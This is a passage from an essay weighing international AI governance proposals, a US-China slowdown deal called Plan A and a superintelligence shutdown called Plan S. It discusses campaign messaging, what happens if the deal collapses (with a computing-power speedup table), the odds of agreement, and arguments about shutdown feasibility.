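Bold demands may win more public support. Transformer doubts that hedged ones can rally many people. Qualifications also tend to get lost when a plan is summarized. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* predicts that most people who encounter the plan will never read it and will reduce it to a few sentences. Axios' *First look* (2026) described a scenario with more than a dozen supplements as a prescription to "slow everything down." A carefully limited plan can therefore provoke the same opposition as a radical one without attracting its supporters.

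A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects elections to reward simplicity too. If AI became the main issue, the commenter argues, candidates would try to outdo each other, and a proposal to take over the AI companies would beat any subtler one. The United States has chosen drastic measures before, such as banning alcohol.

But a demand can be simple without being drastic. "No release without an outside safety test" is as easy to remember as "ban superintelligence." Mobilizing people may also matter less at first than talking to legislators. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians and journalists, which produced an estimated 5 to 10 signatures, or at least 1,000 emails per signature. Public pressure can work on a larger scale, as it did for the Big Ask, which had around 200,000 letter writers and a coalition of more than 100 organizations.

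### What happens if Plan A collapses

Tom Davidson of Forethought, who warned that growing computing power could make a collapsed deal worse than none, is otherwise sympathetic to Plan A. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If computing power grows by a factor of G,

speedup = 5^(log₁₀ G)

| When the deal collapses | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speedup | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
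|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Same | None | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times | Less than a day |

Plan A's safeguard is to let each country destroy the other's data centers. The United States would put nearly all of its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Davidson doubts that either would carry out the threat. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would here deter a country from punishing the other for cheating, because it would lose its own data centers in return. To prevent quick rebuilding, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

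Kokotajlo concedes that governments might not dare to enforce the deal, especially if the country breaking it had a fairly convincing argument that its AI was safe. He still thinks several years of slower, more open research would leave the world better off than it is now.

Davidson leans toward banning new data centers and chip factories instead, and letting AI improve slowly through better software. After a collapse, countries would need time to build the missing computers. He also thinks this option would be easier to reverse, because governments could allow more data centers later but would struggle to demolish valuable ones. That difficulty is another form of the substitute problem, since an early choice can create something that people refuse to give up.

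Kokotajlo would be happy with Davidson's version but sees two main drawbacks: nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and spare computing power helps developers accept a larger safety tax. If a reliable alignment method needed ten times as much computing power, he says, a world that was still building data centers could supply it within a year or two. At the scenario's growth rates, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months in the early 2030s but three to ten years from 2034 on, so his estimate holds only at first.

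### Whether the United States and China could agree

Friedman objects that the scenario assumes the political change it depends on. The United States and China may both fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who should be ahead. Plan A gives China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which would attract Beijing but could make the deal unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspections can reveal cheating, but they can't give either side a reason to stay in the agreement.

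Friedman also thinks Plan A requires each country to have the other's strengths. An American president would have to direct private companies as forcefully as the Chinese government does, despite Congress and the courts, and China would have to become as open to auditors as the United States.

The authors' own estimates give some support to these doubts. They give the deal only about even odds of lasting ten years in good shape. If the 5 to 20 percent chance covers only adoption, the chance that the deal is adopted and lasts that well is about 3 to 10 percent. Friedman reports lower odds of adoption, 3 to 15 percent depending on the author, which would reduce the combined chance to about 2 to 8 percent.

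Defenders reply that many agreements look impossible until the pressure is great enough. Rodriguez and Cox include Kokotajlo's example of the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union coordinated constantly even though they had been adversaries and the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project. But Germany had attacked the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States, and AI has not yet given the United States and China such an obvious common enemy.

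Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He expects this to slow AI development in both countries because Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress. Friedman would start with crisis hotlines, limited inspections of civilian data centers and some relief from export controls, and treat Plan A as a distant possibility. These smaller steps are much easier to imagine, but they may not lead to a full agreement before AI becomes dangerous.

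### Whether a shutdown would be harder to pass

Supporters of Plan S dispute that it is less realistic than Plan A. A commenter on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation?* called Plan A's handover of power to AI in little more than a decade abhorrent, and argued that recent momentum pointed much more toward a shutdown. The British and American bills fit this view, since both would ban superintelligence. A shutdown is also easier to explain than a treaty whose limit on AI capabilities changes over time. People who fear for their jobs have little reason to support a plan under which only 8 percent of Americans still have a job by the mid-2030s.

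Both plans also require governments to find the chips, inspect data centers and persuade China to take part. A government that managed all this might need only a few more steps to reach a full shutdown. This is a good argument against dismissing Plan S as fantasy while treating Plan A as practical. But the last steps could require the greatest sacrifice, because people would have to give up medical advances and economic growth that Plan A allows, perhaps for decades.

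A reply to the commenter gives the main case for Plan A, which is that a deal to stop all AI progress can't last for millennia, so the world would eventually face the same choice again. Supporters of a shutdown can accept this if they want to use the time to find a safer way to build superintelligence. The choice between the plans then depends largely on how long each agreement would last, and Alexander's arms-control examples range from two years to a few decades.
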